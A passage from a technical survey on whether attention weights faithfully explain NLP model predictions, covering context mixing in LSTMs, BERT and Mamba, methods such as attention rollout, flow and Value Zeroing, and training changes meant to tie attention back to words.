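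Vashishth and colleagues also asked people whether the three most heavily weighted words were relevant to the prediction. For IMDB reviews with the original weights, the annotators said yes in 84% of cases. After shuffling, they said no in 88%, yet the model still classified 84% of the reviews correctly, down from 91%. On bAbI questions, shuffling reduced the share of correct answers from 98% to 24%. The annotators' judgments measure plausibility, so they do not establish that the original weights were faithful. But the IMDB results show that attention weights can be highest on words people find relevant even when the model could usually predict correctly without them.

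How much accuracy a model loses without learned attention weights depends on when they are removed. On IMDB, Vashishth and colleagues found that accuracy fell by only 0.8 points when they trained a model with equal weights from the start, but by 6.3 points when they imposed equal weights on a model that had learned its own. The task therefore hardly needs learned attention, but a model trained with it relies on it for some reviews.

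They draw the stronger conclusion that attention over a single text is a gate, a component that scales each hidden state up or down, and so does not reflect the reasoning behind a prediction. Calling it a gate is reasonable, since each score depends only on its own hidden state and not on a second text. But it does not follow that attention fails to reflect the reasoning. With an encoder that processes each word separately, the layer is a gate in the same sense, and there the weight directly scales the word's influence. The argument also applies equally to all encoders, so it cannot explain a difference between them.

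Redundant text can account for much of the stability with both the LSTM and the "average" encoder, but it too leaves the difference between them unexplained. A review is equally repetitive for both, yet Jain and Wallace found the "average" encoder more sensitive to shuffling. Mixing is the obvious candidate for explaining the difference, although the two encoders may also differ in how confident their predictions are and how sharply they focus their attention.

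Jain and Wallace accept that a prediction may have several valid explanations, and that some people will be satisfied with a heatmap that shows one sufficient set of words. They would prefer a model to highlight all the sufficient sets. If the model encodes each word separately and shuffling attention doesn't change the prediction, the main remaining disagreement is whether showing one set is enough. With an LSTM, the more basic problem is that a highlighted word may not belong to any sufficient set, because its hidden state may hold evidence from other words.

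## Mixing inside BERT and later transformers

The BERT heatmaps in Chrysostomou and Aletras's decision-flip test came from an added pooling layer. An ordinary BERT classifier has no such layer. It puts a special classification token before the text (a token is a word or part of a word), and its final layer uses only that token's hidden state.

BERT's own attention is self-attention. BERT-base, the standard version, has 12 layers with 12 heads each. For a text of 122 tokens, it computes about 2.1 million attention weights, compared with 122 for a pooling layer. A common way to make a heatmap from BERT's weights is to take those that the classification token gives to each position in the last layer and average them over the heads.

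Mixing affects both kinds of heatmap. A pooling weight applies to a hidden state that has gone through all 12 layers, and a self-attention weight in the last layer applies to one that has gone through 11.

### How one layer updates a position

Let x_i be the vector at position i when it enters a layer. The layer changes it in four steps.

1. Each head compares position i with every position j and computes attention weights α_ij, which add up to 1.
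2. The layer multiplies each vector x_j by learned matrices to get a value vector f(x_j). It adds these up in proportion to the weights, a_i = Σ_j α_ij f(x_j), and sums the results over the heads.
3. It adds the old vector back, which is called a residual connection, and rescales the result: z_i = LN(x_i + a_i), where LN stands for layer normalisation.
4. It passes z_i through a small feed-forward network, adds z_i back and normalises again. The result is LN(z_i + FFN(z_i)).

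Only the second step brings in information from other positions. The later steps affect how much of that information remains, because the residual connection carries the old vector forward and the feed-forward network can strengthen or weaken it.

In the first layer, x_j is the embedding of token j plus information about its position, so α_ij is a weight on a word. From the second layer on, x_j combines information from multiple tokens. A word can then influence position i directly, or through any other position that received information from it in an earlier layer.

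### How much of a word stays in its place

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured how much each input token contributes to each hidden state in BERT-base. They took the gradient of hidden state h_j with respect to every input vector and computed each token's share:

share of token i in h_j = ‖∂h_j/∂x_i‖ / Σ_k ‖∂h_j/∂x_k‖.

They did this for 408 examples from a paraphrase dataset, with an average length of 58 tokens.

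| | Layer 1 | Layer 6 | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median share of a position's own token | 30.6% | 14.4% | 10.7% |
| Positions where another token has a larger share | 0% | 18% | 30% |

If 58 tokens contributed equally, each would have a 1.7% share, so a token with 10.7% contributes about seven times as much as the average of the others. Labelling the hidden state with its own word is therefore defensible at most positions. But at 30% of positions another token contributes more than the word's own token, and even where the label is right, most of the influence typically comes from other tokens.

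The mixing is also mostly local. The nearest neighbours contribute the most at every depth, though distant tokens gain influence in later layers. When a heatmap shades the wrong word, the right one is therefore often nearby.

Brunner and colleagues then tested whether a hidden state still identifies its token. They trained a linear map from hidden states back to input vectors, then picked the token in the same text whose input vector was closest to the map's output. This method found the right token 93% of the time in the last layer. Another token contributed more to the hidden state at 30% of positions, so the map must have recovered the right token at many of those positions.

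Choosing among 58 candidates is easier than choosing from a whole vocabulary, and the positional information in the input vectors could also help with the match. Brunner and colleagues doubt that position explains the result, citing earlier work in which BERT lost much of its positional information after the third layer.

Neither experiment involves a prediction. They measure mixing and recoverability, and do not test whether any heatmap is faithful.

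### Different weights with the same output

The same paper contains a proof that attention weights are often not unique. Suppose a head's value vectors have only one entry, and three positions have the values 0, 1 and 2. Weights of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 give an output of 1, and so do weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4.

An attention head outputs a weighted sum of value vectors, one per token. If there are more tokens than entries in each vector, some vectors are combinations of others, so some changes to the weights leave the sum unchanged. Because the weights must also stay positive and add up to 1, the proof requires the text to have at least two more tokens than each vector has entries. Value vectors in BERT-base have 64 entries, so a text of 512 tokens leaves at least 447 independent directions in which a head's weights can change without affecting its output.

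Brunner and colleagues propose "effective attention", which subtracts the part of the attention weights that has no effect on the output. Its correlation with raw attention is 1 for texts shorter than 64 tokens and falls as texts get longer. Effective weights can be negative and need not add up to 1, so they are harder to display. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) proposes another version whose weights are non-negative and add up to 1.

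The proof treats the attention weights as free variables. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) points out that a model has to compute them from its hidden states, so whether they are identifiable depends heavily on the dimension of the query and key vectors.

In a two-class model with pooling attention, the final layer reduces each hidden state to a single score, so three words are enough for different attention weights to give the same output. This happens with both a word-by-word encoder and BERT, so it has little to do with mixing and can't explain a difference between them.

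### Tracing attention back to the words

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, tried to correct self-attention for the mixing in earlier layers. Their first method, attention rollout, treats each weight as the proportion of information that moves from one position to another. It averages the heads in each layer and allows for the residual connection by giving half the weight to the old vector:

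A = 0.5 W + 0.5 I,

where W contains the layer's attention weights and I is the identity matrix. Multiplying these matrices from the last layer down to the first gives an estimate of how much each input token contributes.

A two-layer model might process three tokens: the classification token, "terrible" and "film". In the first layer, "film" gives 0.8 of its attention to "terrible" and 0.2 to itself, while the other two tokens attend only to themselves. With the residual connection, the state at "film" becomes 0.4 "terrible" and 0.6 "film". In the second layer, the classification token gives 0.2 of its attention to "terrible" and 0.8 to "film". With the residual connection, these weights become 0.1 and 0.4, and the remaining 0.5 stays with the classification token.

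| | Classification token | terrible | film |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention in layer 2 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Rollout | 0.5 | 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.26 | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 |
| Flow | 0.5 | 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5 | 0.4 |

"Film" scores much higher than "terrible" under raw attention, but "terrible" scores slightly higher under rollout because much of the information that reached the classification token from "film" had come from "terrible".

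The last row shows the second method, attention flow. It treats the weights as pipe capacities and finds the maximum flow between the output and each word. A route's capacity is that of its narrowest pipe, so the route to "terrible" through "film" can carry min(0.4, 0.4) = 0.4. The method computes flow separately for each word, and the results need not add up to 1.

Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a small six-layer transformer. Given the beginning of a sentence, such as "the key to the cabinets", it predicted whether the verb would be singular or plural with 96% accuracy. For comparison, they replaced each token in turn with an unknown-word marker and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer, which they call a blank-out score. The table shows the average rank correlation with these scores (Spearman's ρ, which runs from −1 to 1 like Kendall's τ) over 2,000 sentences.

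| Layer | Raw attention | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| 3 | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| 4 | −0.09 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Blank-out scores depend on the model's output, so this is a test of faithfulness, with the usual weaknesses of deletion tests. It is also good evidence for the mixing hypothesis. Raw attention agrees well with the scores in the first layer, where the weights still apply to words, but the agreement drops sharply in the second. Accounting for the earlier layers restores the agreement.

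The result may not generalise far, though. The task usually depends on one noun, and the correlations varied widely between sentences. On DistilBERT, with 100 film review sentences, all three methods correlated only weakly with gradients, at 0.08 to 0.14. This fits the poor agreement among attribution methods on DistilBERT described earlier.

In generative language models, each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Abnar and Zuidema warn that this biases both rollout and flow towards the start of the text. When *AtMan* (2023) adapted rollout to a generative model, rollout reached a mean average precision of 23.1 on a question-answering dataset, compared with 73.7 for the paper's own method of perturbing attention. Flow required too much computation to run on large models, because the amount grows with the fourth power of the text's length.

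Rollout also leaves out the value vectors and the feed-forward step. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) uses rollout but warns that terms like "information flow" refer to the rollout calculation, not to the exact changes in the hidden states.

### Large weights on small vectors

An attention head's output depends on the value vectors as well as the attention weights. Suppose a head assigns a weight of 0.9 to a token whose value vector has length 0.1, and a weight of 0.1 to a token whose value vector has length 4. The first token contributes a vector of length 0.09 to the output, and the second contributes a vector of length 0.4.

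In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) measured ‖α f(x)‖, the length of a token's transformed vector f(x) after it is multiplied by the attention weight α. They ran BERT-base on 992 passages from Wikipedia. Earlier researchers had found that the separator token, which marks the end of a passage, receives much of the attention. Kobayashi and colleagues found that these large weights mostly fall on small vectors, with a rank correlation of −0.69 between α and ‖f(x)‖, compared with −0.06 for ordinary tokens. The separator token therefore contributes little, even in layers where it receives the most attention.

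Common words showed a similar effect. A word's attention weight was hardly related to its frequency (a correlation of 0.06 with frequency rank), but more common words had shorter vectors (0.75). BERT thus seems to discount words like "the" in a way that a heatmap of attention weights does not show.

The same pattern occurs in current language models, where researchers call such tokens attention sinks. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) reports that the first token often receives the most attention in 98% of the heads in LLaMA and other widely used models. The weights in a head must add up to 1, so a head with nothing useful to add must still attend to some token. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) explains that in a generative model this tends to be the first token because every later position can attend to it, but attention never adds anything from other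 tokens to it.

*One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that sink tokens have the smallest value vectors in both ordinary language models and diffusion language models, which write text by gradually filling in masked tokens. This matches what Kobayashi and colleagues found in BERT.

Sinks can still be useful to a model. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many of the heads involved are largely redundant, but that removing the first token can substantially degrade a model that has learned to rely on it. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites work that treats the sink as a way to limit mixing, and more recent work arguing that it also holds global information that affects the output. A dark first token in a heatmap could therefore reflect limited mixing or global information, and the weight alone doesn't show which.

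### How much the residual connection cancels

A year later, the same group extended the analysis to the residual connection and the normalisation after it. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, split each position's new vector into a part from the other positions and a part from its own old vector. They define the mixing ratio as

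‖part from context‖ / (‖part from context‖ + ‖part from own vector‖).

The table shows the average per layer for BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, depending on what the calculation includes.

| Included in the calculation | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Weights and value vectors | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Weights, with half assigned to the residual connection | 48.6% | 47.9% |
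| Weights, value vectors and residual connection | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| All of these and normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

When all its components are counted, each layer keeps about four fifths of what was at a position, although the attention weights alone make it look as if context replaces almost everything. The attention output is small compared with the old vector, partly because the largest weights fall on the smallest value vectors, and normalisation reduces it further. The third row shows the assumption behind rollout, which overstates the mixing in each layer by a factor of about two and a half.

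Kobayashi and colleagues suggest this is why replacing a head's attention weights with equal ones often caused almost no change in accuracy in other research. However, they measured only mixing and did not compare their scores with the effect of removing words.

The apparent conflict between a mixing ratio of 18.8% and Brunner and colleagues' finding that a token's own share is only 30.6% after one layer may arise partly because the two measures add up contributions differently. Suppose that 57 other tokens each contribute a vector of length 1, all at right angles, and the token's own vector has length 30. The sum of the 57 vectors has length √57, or about 7.5, so the mixing ratio is 7.5/37.5, or 20%. Brunner and colleagues add up the individual lengths instead, which puts the token's own share in the same layer at 30/87, or 34%.

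Small amounts of mixing also accumulate across layers. If each of 12 layers kept 81.2% of its input and these shares simply multiplied, only about 8% of the original input would pass directly through all 12.

### Removing one value vector at a time

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (Mohebbi et al., 2023) raises a related objection to the mixing ratio. The residual connection in a late layer carries forward a vector that already contains context, so counting it as the word's own information understates mixing. The ratio also leaves out the feed-forward network.

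Their alternative, Value Zeroing, works on one layer at a time. To find out how much position i depends on position j, they set the value vector at j to zero in every head, run the rest of the layer, and measure the cosine distance between the old and new outputs at i. The attention weights stay the same because the vectors that determine them don't change.

In one of the test sentences, "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", BERT has to fill in "do" rather than "does", and only "pictures" determines which is right. After fine-tuning, BERT got such sentences right 99% of the time, so it almost certainly depends on the word that determines the verb. These sentences are the closest the literature on BERT comes to a gold standard for a heatmap.

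Mohebbi and colleagues found that raw attention assigned less importance to the decisive words than random scores did. The mixing measure that includes residual connections and normalisation made BERT appear not to use those words at all, while Value Zeroing highlighted them. Raw weights can therefore understate a word's contribution as well as overstate it.

The two further tests below are for the fine-tuned model. The first checks whether the layers that seem to use the decisive word are also those from which a separate classifier can best tell singular from plural. The second combines the layers by rollout and compares the result with blank-out scores.

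| Score | Correlation with what a classifier can read from each layer | Correlation with blank-out scores |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.08 | −0.07 |
| Weights and value vectors | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| The same with residual connection and normalisation | 0.17 | −0.17 |
| Value Zeroing | 0.64 | 0.31 |

Only the second column tests faithfulness to the model's prediction. Value Zeroing has the highest correlation there, but at 0.31 it is still weak. Some of the shortfall may come from combining layers by rollout, and some from the blank-out scores themselves.

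### A word can be recoverable where it has little influence

A hidden state can identify a word without carrying that word's influence on the prediction. Labeling each hidden state in BERT's last layer with its own word can therefore be misleading, even if a linear map can recover 93% of tokens from that layer.

Suppose an encoder gives each position in "The terrible film" a vector with two entries. The first is a code number from which anyone can recover the word at that position perfectly, and the second is the total evidence in the text, which is 4. If the final layer uses only the second entry, the score is 4 whatever the attention weights are. "Terrible" determines the prediction, but a pooling layer could put all its weight on "the" without changing the score.

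*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) supports the same point more strongly by proving that two different prompts to a generative transformer almost never produce the same hidden state at the last token.

1. The squared distance between the two hidden states is a very smooth (real-analytic) function of the model's parameters. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a vanishingly thin set of parameter values.
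2. It isn't zero everywhere, because it is possible to construct parameters that separate the two prompts. Random starting values therefore avoid the thin set with probability 1.
3. A step of gradient descent can stretch or bend the space of parameters but cannot squash a region of it onto that thin set, so training preserves the property.

Two different prompts produce the same hidden state only under special choices, such as giving two tokens identical embeddings or rounding the numbers heavily. Nikolaou and colleagues also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no two prompts with the same state. Their algorithm reconstructs the exact text from the hidden states at every position in a layer by trying tokens from the vocabulary one position at a time.

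The last hidden state determines the whole prompt, not only the last word, and by the same reasoning the state at any position determines every word up to that point. This matters for heatmaps because if a state identifies a hundred words, being able to recover one of them is no reason to label the state with that word. Two prompts also count as different however close their states are, so the theorem doesn't establish how strongly any word affects the output.

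Later work has extended the result and clarified its practical limits. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) studies recovering a prompt from the last layer, where only one answer is correct but it is hard to compute efficiently. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches a proof that even a model's output probabilities determine its prompt. That would include words in the prompt that made almost no difference.

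The training task affects what a position mainly represents. *In Transformer We Trust?* (Mondal and Jagtap, 2026) summarises research by Voita and colleagues that found different patterns in two kinds of model. Models trained to fill in masked words, as BERT is, partly lost each token's identity in the early layers and rebuilt it in the last ones. Models trained to predict the next word lost information about the past as they approached their prediction. In such a model, a late hidden state may reflect the next word more than the word a heatmap would show at that position.

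### Maps that still look right after scrambling

In *LLMs Explain't*, Abdelhalim, Edinger and colleagues (2026) describe a failed attempt to explain language models through attention. They looked for attention heads that link a word to its category, such as "Labradoodle" to "dog", by the usual method of drawing attention maps and tracing the strongest connections.

The first problem they report is that, by the middle layers, a token's hidden state had become much less similar to its original embedding, which they interpret as a loss of token identity. The second is that the attention maps still looked linguistically structured after they shuffled the token embeddings, added noise to the attention scores or swapped positions.

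Brunner and colleagues found that hidden states in BERT became less similar to their embeddings after about the fourth layer, but a linear map could still recover nearly all the tokens. A drop in similarity therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the vectors have lost the word's identity.

The second finding suggests that a map's plausible appearance is poor evidence that the model has found a relation between the words, because a map can look meaningful even when the words behind it are scrambled. Some of the structure that remains after scrambling may come from heads that attend by position, for example always to the previous token. Abdelhalim and colleagues give no figures for either result and did not check the maps against the models' predictions, so their experiments test the assumptions behind attention maps but do not test faithfulness directly.

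### Learning which heads to use

Some heads may follow the words that matter even if the average over all heads does not. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) gives an example in which a language model answers a question about the shortest field goal in a football match. One head in layer 19 attends strongly to the three distances the answer mentions, while two other heads attend to seemingly unrelated parts of the report.

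Their method, AT2, learns a coefficient θ for each head and scores a piece of the input as

score = Σ θ_ℓh × (attention to that piece from head h in layer ℓ).

To learn the coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues remove random parts of the input and fit θ to predict how the probability of the original answer changes. They do this once for each model. After that, scoring a new answer requires only its attention weights.

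AT2's faithfulness was tested by removing the highest-scoring pieces and measuring how far the answer's probability fell, and by checking whether the scores predicted the effects of other random removals. AT2 performed about as well as methods that carry out many removals for every new answer, even where a plain average over heads was quite inaccurate.

This is some of the best evidence that attention weights inside a modern transformer contain usable information about influence, even though mixing weakens the link between positions and words. But AT2 learns which heads to trust from the removals, and a person looking at an uncorrected heatmap does not have that information. AT2 is also trained and tested on removals, so any bias in removal tests would carry over to its scores.

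*Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) instead trains a small network, ExpNet, to predict which words annotators marked as important. For each token, ExpNet takes the attention weights to and from the classification token in each of the 12 heads of BERT's last layer, 24 weights in total. People annotated the test sets for all three datasets, but a language model supplied the training annotations for two of them. The table gives F1 scores for agreement with the test annotations.

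| Method | Film reviews | Grammatical errors | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.258 | 0.387 | 0.293 |
| Raw attention | 0.327 | 0.353 | 0.362 |
| Rollout | 0.133 | 0.347 | 0.356 |
| ExpNet | 0.398 | 0.468 | 0.473 |

Each column covers a dataset that ExpNet had not trained on, so the improvement carries over to new tasks. But the scores measure plausibility, so ExpNet could do well even where BERT relied on words other than those ExpNet picked out. For the same reason, rollout's poor score on film reviews doesn't show that it was unfaithful.

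### Attention in recurrent models that have none

Recurrent networks have returned in models such as Mamba, RWKV and Griffin, which process text in order like an LSTM but train more efficiently. Mamba has no attention layer, but *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models* (2024) shows that its calculations can be rewritten as a form of attention.

In simplified form, one channel of a Mamba layer keeps a state s_t and produces an output y_t:

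s_t = a_t s_{t−1} + b_t x_t, y_t = c_t s_t.

The numbers a_t, b_t and c_t depend on the current input. Substituting each earlier state into the next gives

y_t = Σ_{j≤t} (c_t a_t a_{t−1} ⋯ a_{j+1} b_j) x_j.

The term in brackets acts as an attention weight from position t to position j. If a is always 0.5 and b and c are 1, the weights on the current word and the two before it are 1, 0.5 and 0.25. The weights don't have to add up to 1. An LSTM can't be rewritten this simply, because it passes its previous state through nonlinear functions at every step.

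Each channel has its own set of weights, so a single Mamba layer produces far more attention matrices than a transformer layer, as *Evaluating protein binding interfaces with PUMBA* (2025) notes. *Explaining Modern Gated-Linear RNNs via a Unified Implicit Attention Formulation* (2024) extends the idea to RWKV and Griffin, and finds that the matrices look similar to those of transformers. Both 2024 papers also apply rollout to the matrices.

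For this part of a layer, the weights describe the mixing exactly, which makes these models easier to study than an LSTM. But a, b and c also depend on the words, so the weights capture only part of a word's influence. In later layers, the inputs x_j are already mixtures, so a heatmap of the implicit weights has the same labelling problem as one from BERT.

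## Training changes that tie attention back to words

If mixing makes attention heatmaps unreliable, reducing it during training should make them more reliable. Several groups have tried this by changing the encoder, the training objective or the way the model adds up its hidden states. These changes test the cause more directly than comparing an LSTM with an MLP, because most of the model stays the same. But a training change can also affect how easily a model's predictions flip, and this can look like an improvement in the heatmap.

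### Pushing the hidden states apart

Mohankumar and colleagues, who blamed the trouble on hidden states that point in similar directions, designed two remedies.

Their Orthogonal LSTM changes the update rule. At each step, the LSTM proposes a state ĥ_t. The model adds up all the earlier states, m_t = h_1 + … + h_{t−1}, and removes the part of the proposal that lies along that sum:

h_t = ĥ_t − [(ĥ_t · m_t) / (m_t · m_t)] m_t.

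If the earlier states add up to (2, 0) and the LSTM proposes (3, 1), the new state is (0, 1).

The Diversity LSTM keeps the ordinary update and adds a penalty on conicity, the average similarity between the states and their mean:

loss = classification loss + λ · conicity(h_1, …, h_T).

The weight λ was 0.5 on most datasets. This constraint is softer, since the states can remain similar where that helps accuracy enough.

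The penalty reduced conicity by 71% to 93%. Accuracy mostly stayed within about three points of the ordinary LSTM's, but it fell the most on questions about CNN news articles, from 63.1% to 58.2%. The table also gives the average Pearson correlation between attention weights and gradients.

| Dataset | Conicity, LSTM | Conicity, Diversity LSTM | Correlation with gradients, LSTM | Correlation with gradients, Diversity LSTM |
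|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| IMDB | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Yelp | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Quora | 0.59 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.58 |
| SNLI | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| bAbI, one fact | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.56 | 0.91 |

The correlation rose on all 14 datasets except SNLI. Mohankumar and colleagues report an average relative increase of 65%, but more than half of that comes from two datasets where the correlation started below 0.2. The median increase is about 31%.

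With both remedies, removing hidden states in order of attention flipped decisions sooner on several datasets. The greater sensitivity to shuffling, mentioned earlier, is nearly automatic, because the training change creates the differences between states that make shuffling matter. Both tests act on hidden states, so neither can detect when a state carries evidence from another word.

In a further experiment, the researchers trained a second network for each model to pick out a short rationale, a set of words from which the classifier could still predict the label. On SST, the ordinary LSTM gave 35% of its attention to rationales that covered 24% of the words, so a rationale word got about one and a half times the average weight. The Diversity LSTM gave 62% of its attention to rationales that covered 17.5% of the words, or more than three and a half times the average weight per word. By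 this measure, attention was more concentrated on the rationale in the Diversity LSTM than in the ordinary LSTM on six of eight classification datasets. The ratio barely changed for anemia and fell from 2.1 to 1.65 on Amazon reviews.

The new heatmaps also put less weight on punctuation, whose share of the attention on Yelp fell from 28.6% to 3.1%. Fifteen computer science graduates compared the two models' heatmaps on 200 examples from each of four datasets, and the majority preferred the Diversity LSTM's for 72% of examples on Yelp, 62% on SNLI, 88% on Quora and 99% on the one-fact bAbI questions. These preferences measure plausibility. On SNLI, people preferred the new heatmaps even though these agreed less with gradients than the old ones did.

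All this is reasonable evidence that the remedies work, but weaker evidence that they work by reducing mixing. Low conicity means that the states differ from each other, but they can differ without each one reflecting its own word. For example, an encoder that stored the information about each word one position to the right could have very low conicity, and its heatmap would still shade the wrong words. The Orthogonal LSTM even adds a new way for information to pass between positions, because each state depends on the sum of all the earlier ones.

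### Keeping each state close to its own word

Tutek and Šnajder aimed at the link between state and word directly. Write r_t for the LSTM's output at position t and e_t for the word's embedding. They tried four changes:

- Concatenation places the embedding next to the output, h_t = [r_t; e_t].
- A residual connection adds the two, h_t = r_t + e_t.
- Tying leaves h_t = r_t but adds a penalty to the loss, (δ/T) Σ_t ‖h_t − e_t‖².
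- Masked-word prediction gives the encoder a second task, with its own weight η in the loss. The training procedure selects 15% of the words and hides most of them, and the model must predict the originals from the hidden states. Some selected words stay visible, which rewards an encoder for retaining the word at each position.

In these experiments the embeddings stay frozen, so tying can only move the states towards the embeddings. As δ grows, h_t approaches e_t and the model approaches one with no encoder. Researchers can therefore use tying to move a single architecture gradually from contextualised towards word-by-word representations.

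The table shows how many points of F1 the models with additive attention lost when Tutek and Šnajder shuffled their weights.

| Dataset | Ordinary LSTM | Concatenation | Tying | Masked words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 5.0 | 4.7 | 18.0 | 15.6 |
| AG News | 3.9 | 2.6 | 14.6 | 6.6 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 14.1 | 28.2 | 43.2 | 66.0 |
| IMDB | 13.4 | 14.0 | 43.3 | 26.5 |
| Anemia | 22.4 | 22.2 | 27.6 | 37.7 |

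Before shuffling, the tied models' F1 scores were at most 1.2 points lower than the ordinary models'. When all the attention was on one position in AG News, tying lowered the average probability of the correct class from 0.887 to 0.615, which is much closer to undecided.

Concatenation guarantees that every state contains its own word, yet it barely changed the shuffling results on four of the five datasets. The residual connection did about as well as concatenation, even though it raised the mutual information between embeddings and states on SST from 2.3 to 5.1, slightly above the 4.9 reached with tying. Retaining the word is evidently not enough. With concatenation, the score at a position is w₁ · r_t + w₂ · e_t, and nothing in training discourages the model from relying on the first term, which still holds evidence from the whole text. Tying leaves less room for that evidence. These results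 fit the mixing hypothesis better than the idea that the encoder just forgets its input.

Tying also helps deeper networks, though less. On IMDB, shuffling the attention weights lowered a three-layer LSTM's F1 by 1.4 points without tying and by 21.3 points with it. The drop with tying was about half that of a tied single-layer model.

*Toward Practical Usage of the Attention Mechanism as a Tool for Interpretability* (Tutek and Šnajder, 2022) extended the study to more recurrent architectures. On average, tying lowered the F1 of models with altered attention by 0.14 and raised their Brier score, where higher is worse, by 0.07. Attention to salient words rose by 53.6%. Tutek's thesis reports the share of attention given to words on a published list of 6,800 positive and negative words. Averaged over architectures and depths, that share was about 25% in ordinary models and 38% in tied ones on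 SST, and 26% and 46% on IMDB. With concatenation it was 34% on SST and 38% on IMDB, so concatenation improved the look of the heatmaps more than their response to shuffling.

### Fragility is not the same as faithfulness

Tutek and Šnajder consider sensitivity to shuffling a strength in a model, because it implies that fewer alternative sets of weights would lead to the same prediction. They accept that this does not show whether a large weight on a state reflects the importance of the word at that position.

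The effect of shuffling attention weights on a prediction doesn't show whether the weights belong to the right words. In the earlier example, most of the evidence from "terrible" moved to the state at "film". Shuffling the weights could greatly change that prediction, but a heatmap that highlighted "film" would identify the wrong word. A word-by-word model reading a review that is negative throughout can keep its prediction under any weights, even though each weight belongs to the right word.

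The size of an F1 loss also depends partly on which side of the decision boundary the neutral words happen to fall. Suppose shuffling removes nearly all the evidence, leaving every text close to the boundary. If the neutral words are slightly on the negative side, the model labels everything negative and F1 falls to 0, but if they are slightly on the positive side, it labels everything positive and F1 on a balanced test set is still 67. The same loss of information can therefore lower F1 by 20 points or by nearly 90. Something like this happened on the anemia summaries, where equal weights reduced the F1 of a tied model with dot-product attention from 91.0 to 0. The Brier score is less affected by this problem, and its average increase of 0.07 suggests that the effect of tying is real.

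Removing words from the input would be a better test, but Tutek and Šnajder did not do this. The closest evidence is Jukić and colleagues' finding, described earlier, that a similar penalty made different attribution methods agree more closely. Tutek and Šnajder say their methods are by no means foolproof and call for datasets in which people have marked the words that matter.

### A fixed score for every word

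The Task-Scaling method of Chrysostomou and Aletras leaves the encoder alone and changes the weighted sum. Each word in the vocabulary gets a score s that is the same wherever the word occurs, and the model multiplies the hidden state by it:

c = Σ_t α_t s_t h_t.

Task-Scaling is based on bag-of-words classifiers, which learn one weight per word and are easy to interpret. In the simplest version, Linear Task-Scaling, the model learns a number u for each word and multiplies it by the sum of the entries in the word's embedding e to get the word's score s. A second version learns a separate number for each entry, so s = u · e. A third applies a small convolution to the scaled embedding and then sums the result. If the embeddings are frozen, the first two versions can produce the same scores, because both can give each word any score. Any difference between them then comes from how training proceeds.

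Unlike an attention weight, s can be negative or greater than 1. If s is close to zero for "the", what the encoder has stored at "the" barely affects the prediction. The states are as mixed as before, but the model can suppress evidence stored at uninformative words.

Among the tests of these remedies, Chrysostomou and Aletras's is the most relevant to heatmaps because they deleted words from the input. Each cell below gives the result without Linear Task-Scaling, then with it. Lower is better in the first two results columns, and higher is better in the last.

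| Encoder | Words removed before a flip, by weight × gradient | Words removed before a flip, by weight alone | Flips from removing the top word, by weight alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 52% → 29% | 59% → 46% | 4.8% → 6.2% |
| GRU | 43% → 16% | 57% → 45% | 6.2% → 5.7% |
| LSTM | 44% → 20% | 56% → 48% | 6.2% → 4.8% |
| CNN | 27% → 16% | 45% → 47% | 9.3% → 6.2% |
| MLP | 17% → 15% | 41% → 43% | 8.0% → 6.0% |

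With weight times gradient, the GRU catches up with the CNN and the MLP, and the LSTM nearly does. BERT improves by 23 points but still lags. The MLP gains only 2 points. The mixing hypothesis predicts this because the MLP has no mixing to counteract, but the MLP also had the least room to improve. F1 barely changes for most models and rises by about three points for the LSTM on SST.

The results are weaker for the plain attention weights, which heatmaps usually show. Removing the most attended word flips fewer decisions than before for every encoder except BERT, and with the convolutional version, BERT gets worse too (3.7%). The share of words removed improves only for the three contextualised encoders.

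This may be because position t now contributes α_t s_t (w · h_t) to the score. The weight times its gradient still recovers this whole contribution, but the weight alone omits s_t. When s_t accounts for part of the selection between words, a heatmap of α shows less of that selection. Showing α_t s_t instead would be a natural fix, but Chrysostomou and Aletras ranked words only by the weight, its gradient and the product of the two.

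Another reason for caution is that Task-Scaling also improved the flip results in most cases for word omission, Integrated Gradients and input times gradient, which don't use attention weights as scores. Either the models became easier to explain by any method, or their predictions became easier to flip. Easier flipping would explain some of the gain, but not a fall in the top-word flips.

### Guiding or pruning attention in transformers

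BERT's remaining gap led to a follow-up for transformers by Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Enjoy the Salience*. It works on BERT's own attention, using the classification token's average weights in the last layer. Before training, a keyword extractor called TextRank scores the words of each text. It links words that occur near each other and gives a high score to those with many well-connected neighbours, without using the labels. The training loss then includes a penalty for attention that departs from these scores:

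loss = classification loss + λ · KL(α, σ),

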